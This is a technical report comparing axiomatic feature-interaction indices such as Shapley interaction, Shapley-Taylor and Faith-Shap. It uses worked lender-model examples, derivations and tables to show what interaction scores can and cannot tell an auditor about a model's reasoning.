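# Axiomatic feature-interaction scores and their reliability for auditing model reasoning

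## What a feature interaction is and what an auditor would want to learn from it

Feature-interaction scores describe how groups of input features jointly affect one of a machine-learning model's outputs. A feature is any unit of the input that can be present or absent, such as a word in a review, a phrase in a prompt or a column in a loan application. Interaction scores extend the older practice of feature attribution, which scores each feature for its share in a prediction. An interaction index also scores pairs, triples and larger groups, so the explanation can separately show effects that features have only in combination.

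Most of these indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The designer of an index chooses axioms, which are properties a sensible division should have, and looks for a rule that satisfies them all. The best-known results are the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Integrated Hessians. They can give different scores for the same model and input, which is awkward for an auditor, someone who checks a model on behalf of a regulator, a customer or its own developer.

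Interactions matter to an auditor because some tasks are impossible without them. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives the example of negation. A model that rates the sentiment of a text should show an interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" that follows it, and if nobody can detect one, the model needs fixing.

### A model that needs both features

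For example, a lender's model might output 1 (approve) only when an applicant's file shows both a steady income (feature 1) and a clean repayment record (feature 2), and 0 otherwise. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and a stated rule fills in the rest, usually with values from a reference input called the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal and is covered in a later section; here, absent features are set to zero. For the lender's model, v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, and v({1,2}) is 1.

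A second lender awards half a point for each feature, so its value function is 0, ½, ½, 1. A third approves if either feature is present, so its value function is 0, 1, 1, 1. An applicant who loses the clean repayment record drops to 0 with the first lender and ½ with the second, but keeps the full score with the third. The standard single-feature scores are the same for all three lenders.

| | Needs both | Adds halves | Needs either |
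|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs v(∅), v({1}), v({2}), v({1,2}) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, ½, ½, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values of features 1 and 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated Gradients of features 1 and 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Möbius coefficients of {1}, {2}, {1,2} | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from adding the features one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. Its value for feature i is the average credit over all orders. With n features in the full set N,

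φᵢ(v) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i} of |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ).

For the lender that needs both, whichever feature arrives second gets the whole 1, and each arrives second half the time.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for neural networks, uses derivatives instead of on-off switches. It moves along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x and adds up the slope of the model F in each feature's direction:

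IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works this out for the product x₁x₂, the first lender's model in continuous form. At the point (α, α), the slope with respect to x₁ is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients sometimes disagree. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Its value function is again 0, 0, 0, 1, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because that feature is smaller along the whole path. Sundararajan et al. call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

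Equal scores are poor evidence that two features play the same part in a prediction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect in the presence of the others. Each feature was labelled by whether the others left its effect unchanged, amplified it, made it redundant, switched it off or reversed it. The study also computed SHAP values, the usual adaptation of the Shapley value to machine learning. On eight real tabular datasets with six families of model, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. The labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts, so the rough size of this percentage matters more than the exact figure.

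### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

The simplest test for an interaction between features i and j is to ask whether adding both changes the output by more or less than the two separate changes combined. In a context T, meaning a set of other features already present, the discrete derivative is

δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

With two features, the only context is the empty one. The lender that needs both gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the lender that adds halves gives 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0, and the lender that needs either gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive value indicates synergy, and the negative value in this example indicates redundancy, though negative values can have other causes.

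The discrete derivative of two features can depend on whether a third is present. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 when feature 3 is absent and 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2 when it is present.

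Möbius coefficients (economists also know them as Harsanyi dividends) sort this out by giving every group exactly the part of the output that no smaller group accounts for:

m(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

For the value function 0, 0, 0, 1, the empty set has m = 0, each single feature has m = 0 − 0 = 0, and the pair has m = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The model's output therefore comes entirely from the pair. In the three-feature function, each coefficient is the number in front of the matching term, so m({1,2}) = 1 and m({1,2,3}) = 1. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of S gives v(S), so the full list of coefficients contains the same information as the full list of outputs.

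The coefficients also explain why single-feature scores lose so much information. The Shapley value divides each m(S) equally among the members of S, and a feature's total doesn't show which sets its shares came from. The shares can even cancel. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, considers a value function that is 1 for feature 1 alone and for features 2 and 3 together, and 0 for every other set. All three Shapley values are 0, so an auditor who drops features with a score of zero would drop all three features. The Möbius coefficients show how the shares cancel. They are 1 for {1}, −1 for {1,2}, −1 for {1,3} and 1 for {2,3}, so feature 1 receives 1 − ½ − ½ and features 2 and 3 each receive ½ − ½.

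Reporting every Möbius coefficient is impractical because 20 features form more than a million groups. An explanation therefore has a maximum order, which is the largest group size it may score. With a maximum order of 2, those 20 features need only 210 scores. For the lender that requires both features, an explanation with a maximum order of 1 has only two scores, and the Shapley value sets each to ½. A maximum order of 2 adds a score for the pair, so the explanation can report the Möbius coefficients 0, 0 and 1 exactly. When a model has interactions larger than the maximum order, the index must either fold them into the scores of smaller groups or leave them out.

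### The four shared axioms

An index assigns a number I_S(v) to every non-empty group S of at most k features, where k is the maximum order. Four requirements recur in the literature, stated here in the form that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal use for groups.

- Linearity: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. In symbols, I_S(a·v + c·w) = a·I_S(v) + c·I_S(w).
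- Dummy: a feature that changes the output by the same amount in every context gets that amount as its own score and takes part in no interaction. If v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) = v({i}) − v(∅) for every T without i, then I_{i}(v) = v({i}) − v(∅), and I_S(v) = 0 for every larger group S that contains i.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features relabels the scores and does nothing else. For any reordering π, I_{πS}(πv) = I_S(v).
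- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores of all groups with 1 to k members add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

For single features, as Sarpong and Commey recount, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, which is a large part of its appeal. Once pairs get scores too, the rule is no longer unique, even with just two features. For any number a, a rule can give each feature its own Möbius coefficient plus a times m({1,2}), and give the pair the remaining (1 − 2a) times m({1,2}). Whatever the value of a, this rule is linear and symmetric, and its scores add up to the right total. It also satisfies the dummy axiom, since a dummy feature makes m({1,2}) zero.

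For the lender that needs both, each feature scores a and the pair scores 1 − 2a. The pair gets 1 when a = 0 but nothing when a = ½, although the model is pure interaction. So an auditor learns very little about what a pair's score means from knowing that the method "satisfies the standard axioms". The meaning depends on what the designer adds next. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, point out that Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor share their axioms up to a point, then each add a different requirement to arrive at a single rule. The Shapley interaction index instead gives up efficiency.

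### What "the interaction" of a group can mean

Some disagreements arise because people use the word "interaction" for different quantities, not because they disagree about axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish the marginal interaction of a group of features, which excludes everything its subgroups account for, from its total interaction, which includes them. A third kind of score, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues call a partial effect, averages the group's discrete derivative over contexts.

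The three-feature function shows how much these quantities can differ. For features 1 and 2, the joint effect beyond the subgroups is m({1,2}) = 1. The total effect of the group is v({1,2}) − v(∅) = 3, most of which the two features would contribute separately. The discrete derivative is 1 without feature 3 and 2 with it, so its plain average over contexts is 1.5. All three numbers are correct, but only the first isolates the pair, and only the third accounts for how the pair behaves when other features are present.

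On a real model, the sign of a word's effect can also depend on which quantity the auditor asks for. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Although the word "but" lowered the score on its own, it raised the score when averaged over contexts, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

Even once the quantity is settled, a pair's score doesn't show how the two features combine. Oh observes that an OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with one input off have the same pairwise Shapley interaction value. Suppose a coin flip fills in each absent feature. With neither feature present, only feature 1, only feature 2, and both, the average outputs are ¾, 1, 1, 1 for OR and ¼, ½, 0, 0 for AND (with feature 1 on and feature 2 off). Both give a discrete derivative of −¼, although each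 feature makes the other unnecessary in the OR case, while the feature that is off blocks the one that is on in the AND case.

In Oh's tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone were never enough to distinguish these two situations. When Oh combined them with the attribution of the remaining features, the labels had an overall accuracy of 0.88–0.91, about the same as those from Oh's own method. The coin-flip example suggests why this helped, since the single-feature Möbius coefficients are ¼ and ¼ for OR but ¼ and −¼ for AND. An auditor should read a pair's score alongside the scores of its two features.

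### What an auditor could claim

Suppose the auditor has sound scores for the first lender's model. The auditor could report a modest finding about masked inputs, such as that restoring income and repayment record together from the baseline raises the output by more than the sum of the increases from restoring each alone. Set-based scores summarise this kind of fact, and anyone can check it by running the model. A discrete derivative for a group of s features in one context takes 2ˢ runs. An exact average over all contexts takes 2ⁿ runs for a model with n features, so the auditor may have to estimate it. The auditor can also add up the scores to predict outputs on other masked inputs, then compare the predictions with the model's actual outputs. The finding holds for the stated baseline and replacement rule, and it needs no further assumptions about the world.

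Applicants usually want to know what would happen if their income went up. Masking tests a different change, because it replaces the income with a reference value, while a raise moves it to a new value that may be nowhere near the reference. Consider two models of a single feature, f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x², with baseline 0 and input 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both models. But at the input, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. Scores for groups of features cannot distinguish the models either, since there is only one feature.

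Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat the auditor's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with a feature near the input and that it falls. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. This result covers the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores may still be informative about a particular model, but the paper also reports failures on average across eight standard datasets.

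They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model at the changed inputs, which seems right for this purpose. If a raise would also change the applicant's debt ratio, the auditor needs a causal account of which features change together, and the model cannot provide one. One error Sarpong and Commey found in published applied work is reading a score as the effect of a one-unit increase.

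The most ambitious finding is about the model's internal computation, such as whether it weighs the two facts together or looks up a stored case. This is what people usually mean when they ask about a model's reasoning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses a distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. One network might multiply the two features, and another might add them and check whether the sum reaches 2. On inputs of 0 and 1, the two networks are weakly equivalent and have the same value function: 0, 0, 0, 1.

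The interaction scores covered in this report cannot distinguish between systems that produce the same outputs in different ways. For gradient-based methods, this is deliberate. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to get identical attributions, however different their internals. They had a good reason, since a score that changed with irrelevant implementation details would be useless for dividing up credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP also satisfies the axiom. Set-based indices always satisfy it because they use only outputs.

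He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how many trials it takes to tell apart two networks that behave identically but compute differently. They built a recurrent network, in which the signal reaches the output through every other unit, and a feed-forward chain, in which it follows a single path. The two have the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

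Trained models can differ in the same way. He et al. compared training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. One run carried the answer to a task in one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and reached 99% accuracy, while another used five heads and reached 97%. The two runs may not agree on every input, so the constructed pair demonstrates the point more cleanly.

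A finding about a model's internal computation therefore requires access to its internals. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a mechanistic claim. The analysis must examine internal parts of the model, and it must intervene on them to establish cause and effect. They exclude SHAP and Integrated Gradients from this category because these methods identify which inputs matter without showing how the model processes them. They also acknowledge that mechanistic analysis is resource-intensive and often finds only some of the pathways behind a behaviour.

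Interaction scores still limit how the model could be computing its outputs. If the discrete derivative of two features is not zero, the model must combine them somewhere in a way that isn't just adding their separate effects. Finding where and how it does this requires recordings and interventions inside the model.

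## Set-based indices and the axioms that single out each one

A set-based index scores groups of features using only the model's outputs when each feature is either kept or replaced. The best-known ones are the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. All six satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They differ mostly in how they handle interactions larger than the maximum order.

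### Why the shared axioms run out

Several of the uniqueness proofs start from pure interactions, which game theorists call unanimity games. The pure interaction for a set R of features is the value function u_R(S), which is 1 if S contains every member of R and 0 otherwise. The lender's requirement of both a steady income and a clean repayment record is an example with two features. If a stricter lender also required collateral and a guarantor, the interaction would have four.

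Since the Möbius coefficients of the subsets of S add up to v(S), every value function is a constant plus a sum of pure interactions weighted by those coefficients. A linear index's scores for pure interactions therefore determine its scores for every model. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use this fact to present a short proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the four shared axioms for single features. In a pure interaction among a set R of t features, a feature outside R never changes the output, so the dummy axiom gives it a score of 0. By efficiency, the scores of the features in R add up to 1, and by symmetry they are equal, so each is 1/t. Linearity then extends this equal split to every model.

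Now let the explanation score pairs as well. Features outside R still get 0, and so does any pair that contains one. Symmetry gives every member of R the same score a and every pair inside R the same score b. Efficiency then requires

t × a + t(t − 1)/2 × b = 1,

which is one equation with two unknowns. For the lender with four requirements it becomes 4a + 6b = 1. Each feature could get ¼ and the pairs nothing, or each pair could get 1/6 and the features nothing, or each feature could get −1/5 and each pair 3/10. The second of these solutions is Shapley-Taylor and the third is Faith-Shap. A higher maximum order adds unknowns but no equations, so the designer needs a further axiom to choose a solution for every t.

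Without efficiency there is even more freedom. The discrete derivative of a group S in a context T extends the version for pairs:

δ_S v(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L).

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens showed in 1999 that any index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms is a weighted sum of these derivatives, and that the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) used this result to build a general estimation method. They describe how to define a unique Shapley interaction index as an open research question.

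### The Shapley interaction index and its Banzhaf counterpart

The Shapley interaction index is

I_S(v) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × δ_S v(T).

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the weights by merging the members of S into one artificial feature and placing it in a random order with all the other features. The index is the average, over all orders, of the discrete derivative of S in the context of the features that come before it. If S has one member, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

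Its extra axiom is the recursive axiom. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) restates it along with the original uniqueness theorem. For any member j of a group S with at least two members, the score of S must equal the score of S∖{j} when j is always present minus its score when j is always absent. For a pair {i, j}, this is the Shapley value of i with j present minus the Shapley value of i with j absent.

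Uniqueness follows easily from the axioms. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, applied only to single features, force their scores to be Shapley values. The recursive axiom then determines each pair's score from two Shapley values in smaller games, each triple's score from two pairwise scores, and so on for larger sets.

The same recursion gives the share of a pure interaction that the index assigns to each pair. If the guarantor is always present, the strict lender has three requirements left, so collateral has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the guarantor is always absent, the lender never approves and collateral gets 0. The pair scores the difference, 1/3. In general, for a pure interaction among t features, fixing one member of a pair as present leaves a pure interaction among t − 1 features, so each pair scores 1/(t − 1).

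The Shapley interaction index's scores don't add up to the output. The single-feature scores already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so efficiency over all groups would require the remaining scores to sum to zero, and in general they don't. For a pure interaction of size 1 among t features, the single-feature scores sum to 1 and the pair scores add another t/2.

Gevaert and Saeys think this is reasonable in game theory, where the aim is to pay the players. Paying two players individually and then again as a pair would make no sense, so the interaction index is extra information alongside the payments. In machine learning, they see a case for efficiency over groups, because the explanation divides a model's behaviour into direct effects and interaction effects.

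Critics of the recursive axiom call it technical and suspect that its only purpose is to force uniqueness. Gevaert and Saeys therefore prefer a later replacement, reduced partnership consistency. A partnership is a group of features that have no effect unless all of them are present. The axiom requires a partnership's interaction score to equal the score it would get as one merged feature. This is easier to accept because a partnership does behave like one feature. The axiom also leads to the same share in the strict lender's model, where collateral and guarantor form a partnership. Merging them leaves three features, each with a Shapley value of 1/3.

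The Banzhaf interaction index replaces the Shapley weights with equal ones:

I_S(v) = 1/2^(n − |S|) × Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of δ_S v(T).

The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally, whatever its size. A pair in a pure interaction among t features has a nonzero discrete derivative in only one of the 2^(t − 2) contexts drawn from the other members, so it scores 1/2^(t − 2). Generalised 2-efficiency is the axiom that separates this index from the Shapley version. It requires that if an analyst merges features i and j into one, the merged feature's interaction with any group equals the sum of i's and j's interactions with that group.

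Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue that this suits model explanation better than efficiency does. In their example, one parser keeps "isn't" whole and another splits it into "is" and "n't". The choice of parser shouldn't change the word's total influence.

A random forest trained on census data had two columns with the same information about education. For one person, the Shapley interaction indices of these columns with marital status were −0.032 and 0.123, which sum to 0.091. After the columns were merged, the index was 0.161. With the Banzhaf index, the merged column's interaction equals the sum of the separate ones by construction.

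Patel and colleagues derive the Banzhaf index from fewer axioms than Grabisch and Roubens used. They keep symmetry, generalised 2-efficiency and a limit condition, under which the group of all features scores exactly its Möbius coefficient. They replace linearity, dummy and the recursive axiom with monotonicity, under which a group's score must rise if its discrete derivative rises in some context and falls in none. However, the scores do not sum to a fixed total, even for single features.

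### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, repair the Shapley interaction index so that it satisfies efficiency. (The n in "n-Shapley" is the maximum order, not the number of features.) Groups of the maximum size keep their Shapley interaction scores, and smaller groups absorb the correction. With a maximum order of 2, the main effect of feature i is

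Φᵢ = φᵢ − ½ × Σ over j ≠ i of I_{i,j}(v).

So each feature's score falls by half of every interaction it takes part in. Higher orders build on lower ones. Moving from order k − 1 to order k adds a term to the score of every group S with fewer than k members. This term is the sum of the Shapley interaction scores of all k-member groups that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B with index k − |S|. The Bernoulli numbers are a standard sequence that begins 1, −½, 1/6, 0, and no other multipliers give the right total.

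For the lender with four requirements, each feature's main effect is its Shapley value of ¼ minus half the sum of its three pairwise interactions, which are 1/3 each. The main effect is therefore −¼, even though each requirement is necessary for approval. The six pairwise interactions sum to 2, so the four main effects must sum to −1 to bring the total to 1.

If the maximum order equals the number of features, no surplus remains and the scores are exactly the Möbius coefficients. n-Shapley values therefore range from ordinary Shapley values to a complete description of the value function. Bordt and von Luxburg also give a formula for every order in between, which shows how much of each large interaction is assigned to each smaller group.

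### Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues dropped the recursive axiom, required efficiency over all groups, and added the interaction distribution axiom. This axiom applies to "interaction functions", which are pure interactions multiplied by a constant. If k is the size of the largest groups the explanation may score, then for an interaction function on a set T, every strict subset of T with fewer than k members must score 0. So a three-way interaction can contribute to a pair's score only when k is 2.

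The definition again uses random orderings, but without gluing features together. Arrange all the features in a random order. A group S with fewer than k members scores δ_S v(∅), which is its Möbius coefficient and doesn't depend on the order. A group with exactly k members scores its discrete derivative in the context of the features that come before all its members. The average over orders is

I_S(v) = k/n × Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of δ_S v(T) / (n − 1 choose |T|), for |S| = k.

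For k = 1 this is the Shapley value.

The uniqueness proof uses the new axiom to settle the choices that efficiency left open. In a pure interaction among t features, any group with a member from outside scores 0 by the dummy axiom. If t is less than k, all the smaller subsets score 0 by the new axiom, so the interacting group itself scores 1. If t is k or more, only groups of size k can have nonzero scores, and by symmetry each scores 1 divided by (t choose k). With a maximum order of 2, each pair of the strict lender's requirements scores 1/6 and each single requirement scores 0.

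The name comes from a link to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the model's expected output is a function g(p), where g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the input. We can expand g around p = 0 up to order k − 1 and keep the exact remainder. The terms of the expansion are the scores of groups smaller than k, and the remainder, split by group, gives the scores of groups of size k. The smaller groups' scores depend only on what happens close to the baseline because a Taylor series takes its derivatives at the starting point.

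### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. For single features, it is the solution to a regression problem. Among all ways to give each feature one number, the Shapley values make the sums over present features match the model's outputs on masked inputs as closely as possible, under a particular weighting of those inputs and with an exact match at the input and the baseline. Tsai and colleagues keep the regression and let it use larger groups. They choose the scores I_T to minimise

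Σ over S ⊆ N of μ(S) × ( v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of I_T )²,

where μ(S) is the weight on the masked input with S present. Here the empty set also gets a score, which acts as the intercept.

For example, suppose we fit the regression to a lender's decisions, where the output is 1 if a file meets all three requirements and 0 otherwise. Let each feature have score a and each pair score b. An exact match on the full file requires 3a + 3b = 1. The predicted output is a for a file that meets one requirement and 2a + b for a file that meets two, while the true output is 0 for both. All six of these files have the same weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6, so each pair gets 1/2. The feature scores are negative because lowering a from 0 to −1/6 halves the error on files that meet two requirements, from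 1/3 to 1/6, although it introduces an error of 1/6 on files that meet one.

The uniqueness theorem rests on what each axiom requires of the weights. Any best-fit index is linear. It satisfies symmetry exactly when μ(S) depends only on the size of S, and efficiency exactly when the weights on the empty set and the full set are infinite, which forces an exact match there. With the dummy axiom as well, only one index remains, and its weights are

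μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / ( (n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ), for 0 < |S| < n.

These are the weights that produce the ordinary Shapley values. They are much larger for nearly empty and nearly full inputs than for those in between. With ten features, a masked input with one feature present has 70 times the weight of one with five present.

Tsai and colleagues also express Faith-Shap in Möbius coefficients. A group S scores

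m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × (k choose |S|) × Σ over T ⊃ S with |T| > k of (|T| − 1 choose k) / (|T| + k − 1 choose k + |S|) × m(T).

For a pure interaction among t > 2 features, the only nonzero coefficient is m(R) = 1. With k = 2 and a pair inside R, the factors before the sum come to ½. The ratio inside it has numerator (t − 1)(t − 2)/2 and denominator (t + 1)t(t − 1)(t − 2)/24, so it simplifies to 12/(t(t + 1)). Each pair therefore gets

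6 / (t(t + 1)).

For a single feature, the factors before the sum multiply to −2/3 and the ratio is 3(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)), so each feature gets −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)). These formulas give ½ and −1/6 when t = 3, matching the regression above, and 3/10 and −1/5 when t = 4.

Faith-Banzhaf comes from the same regression, with equal weight on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and no exact constraints. Tsai and colleagues prove that, for three or more features, it is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and generalised 2-efficiency. Its scores for the largest groups equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index, and Patel and colleagues also use this connection to defend that index. The fit does not have to match the model's output at the baseline, so its intercept can be wrong. For the strict lender, the intercept is 3/16, but the output for an empty file is 0.

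### Six answers for one interaction

The table lists the axioms each index satisfies. "Best fit" means that all of an index's scores together solve a single regression of the kind Tsai and colleagues define.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency over groups | Recursive | Generalised 2-efficiency | Interaction distribution | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
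| Banzhaf interaction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| n-Shapley | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The next table shows how each index divides a pure interaction among t features when the maximum order is 2. The last two columns are for the lender with four requirements, whose output rises by 1 from baseline to input.

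| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Feature and pair at t = 4 | Sum of scores at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | ¼, 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | 1/8, ¼ | 2 |
| n-Shapley | −(t − 2)/(2t) | 1/(t − 1) | −¼, 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/(t choose 2) | 0, 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −1/5, 3/10 | 1 |
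| Faith-Banzhaf | −(t − 2)/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | −¼, ¼ | ½ |

The gaps widen as the interaction involves more requirements. With ten, a pair scores 0.111 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.055 under Faith-Shap, 0.022 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.004 under the Banzhaf index.

The pair scores differ only in how many other features tend to be present when the index measures the interaction. Let each other feature be present with probability p, and let D(p) be the pair's expected discrete derivative. All the pair scores in the table are weighted averages of D(p):

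- The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values weight every p equally.
- Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which favours inputs close to the baseline.
- Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which favours inputs with about half the features present.
- The two Banzhaf indices use only p = ½.

For a pure interaction, D(p) is p^(t − 2), which is large only when p is close to 1. That is why Shapley-Taylor gives such a pair less than Faith-Shap does, and why the Banzhaf share shrinks so quickly as t grows. (Faith-Shap's preference for half-full inputs may seem odd, since its regression favours nearly empty and nearly full ones. But the regression weights apply to errors in the output, and this weighting applies to the pair's discrete derivative.)

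### The dispute over the extra axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the interaction distribution axiom by arguing that a score should measure what its label suggests. If the explanation goes up to triples, a pair's score should describe only that pair, not any larger group containing it. Anyone can then check the score with four runs of the model. They concede that scores for the largest groups are still mixtures, because they also include all interactions above the maximum order. Raising the maximum order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

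A main objection to the Shapley interaction index is that it inflates scores. In a pure interaction among t features, the pairwise scores sum to t/2, although the output to be divided is only 1. An auditor can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the inflation depends on the number of interacting features, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

Tsai and colleagues accept the complaint about efficiency but reject the new axiom. They consider the new axiom and the recursive axiom less natural than the original four. Shapley-Taylor scores its smaller groups only in the empty context, whereas the Shapley value, which it is supposed to extend, uses every context. All remaining effects are then assigned to the largest groups, whose scores can't represent them accurately. Best fit, by contrast, is a property the Shapley value already has, and many people use Shapley values for that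 reason.

For the strict lender, each index is closer to the true output on some files. When a file lacks one requirement, the true output is 0, but the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to ½ and the Faith-Shap scores to 0.3. When a file meets only one requirement, the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 0, which is correct, and the Faith-Shap scores to −0.2. Overall, Faith-Shap has the smaller weighted squared error, about 0.138 against 0.271, as it must, because it minimises the error under these weights.

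Best fit acts as an extra axiom in the uniqueness theorem, although Tsai and colleagues present it as an alternative to adding one. n-Shapley values satisfy the four shared axioms, and the theorem excludes them only because they don't solve the regression. Their weighted error for the strict lender is 0.146, barely higher than Faith-Shap's. An auditor who wants accurate predictions on masked inputs therefore has a good reason to choose Faith-Shap over Shapley-Taylor, but a much weaker reason to choose it over n-Shapley values, at least for an interaction of this size.

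Later work has also weakened the claim that only Faith-Shap gives a best fit. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the pairwise Shapley interaction index also solves a weighted least-squares problem. They leave the approximation built from ordinary Shapley values unchanged and add a correction from the pair scores, whereas Faith-Shap fits features and pairs together. For groups of three or more features, they conjecture a similar result, which their experiments support but they have not proved.

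They also object that Faith-Shap's scores change with the maximum order. In a pure interaction among three features, Faith-Shap gives a pair 1/2 when the maximum order is 2 and 0 when it is 3. Shapley-Taylor's score also drops, from 1/3 to 0, while the Shapley interaction index stays at 1/2. Tsai and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, because the scores of an efficient index have to depend on which groups can share the output. They are right that some dependence is unavoidable if the scores must add up. But it means that pair scores from two audits aren't comparable if the audits used different maximum orders.

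Patel and colleagues object to Shapley-Taylor because of this same drop to 0. For the model c·x₁x₂x₃ with a maximum order of 3, the index gives features 1 and 2 a pair score of 0 however large c is, which violates monotonicity. They find this counterintuitive, since each feature's effect depends more on the other as c grows. Dhamdhere and colleagues would reply that the effect belongs to the triple, whose score does grow with c. The disagreement is about what "interaction" means. Patel and colleagues mean an average over contexts, Dhamdhere and colleagues mean whatever the smaller groups of features leave unexplained, and no axiom can settle which of the two an auditor needs to know.

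### When the choice makes no difference

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the model has no interactions above the maximum order, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients. The proof covers value functions that fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. It also covers those that condition on the present features, provided the features are statistically independent. Consistent with this, the formulas in the second table give 1 to the pair and 0 to each feature for all three indices at t = 2.

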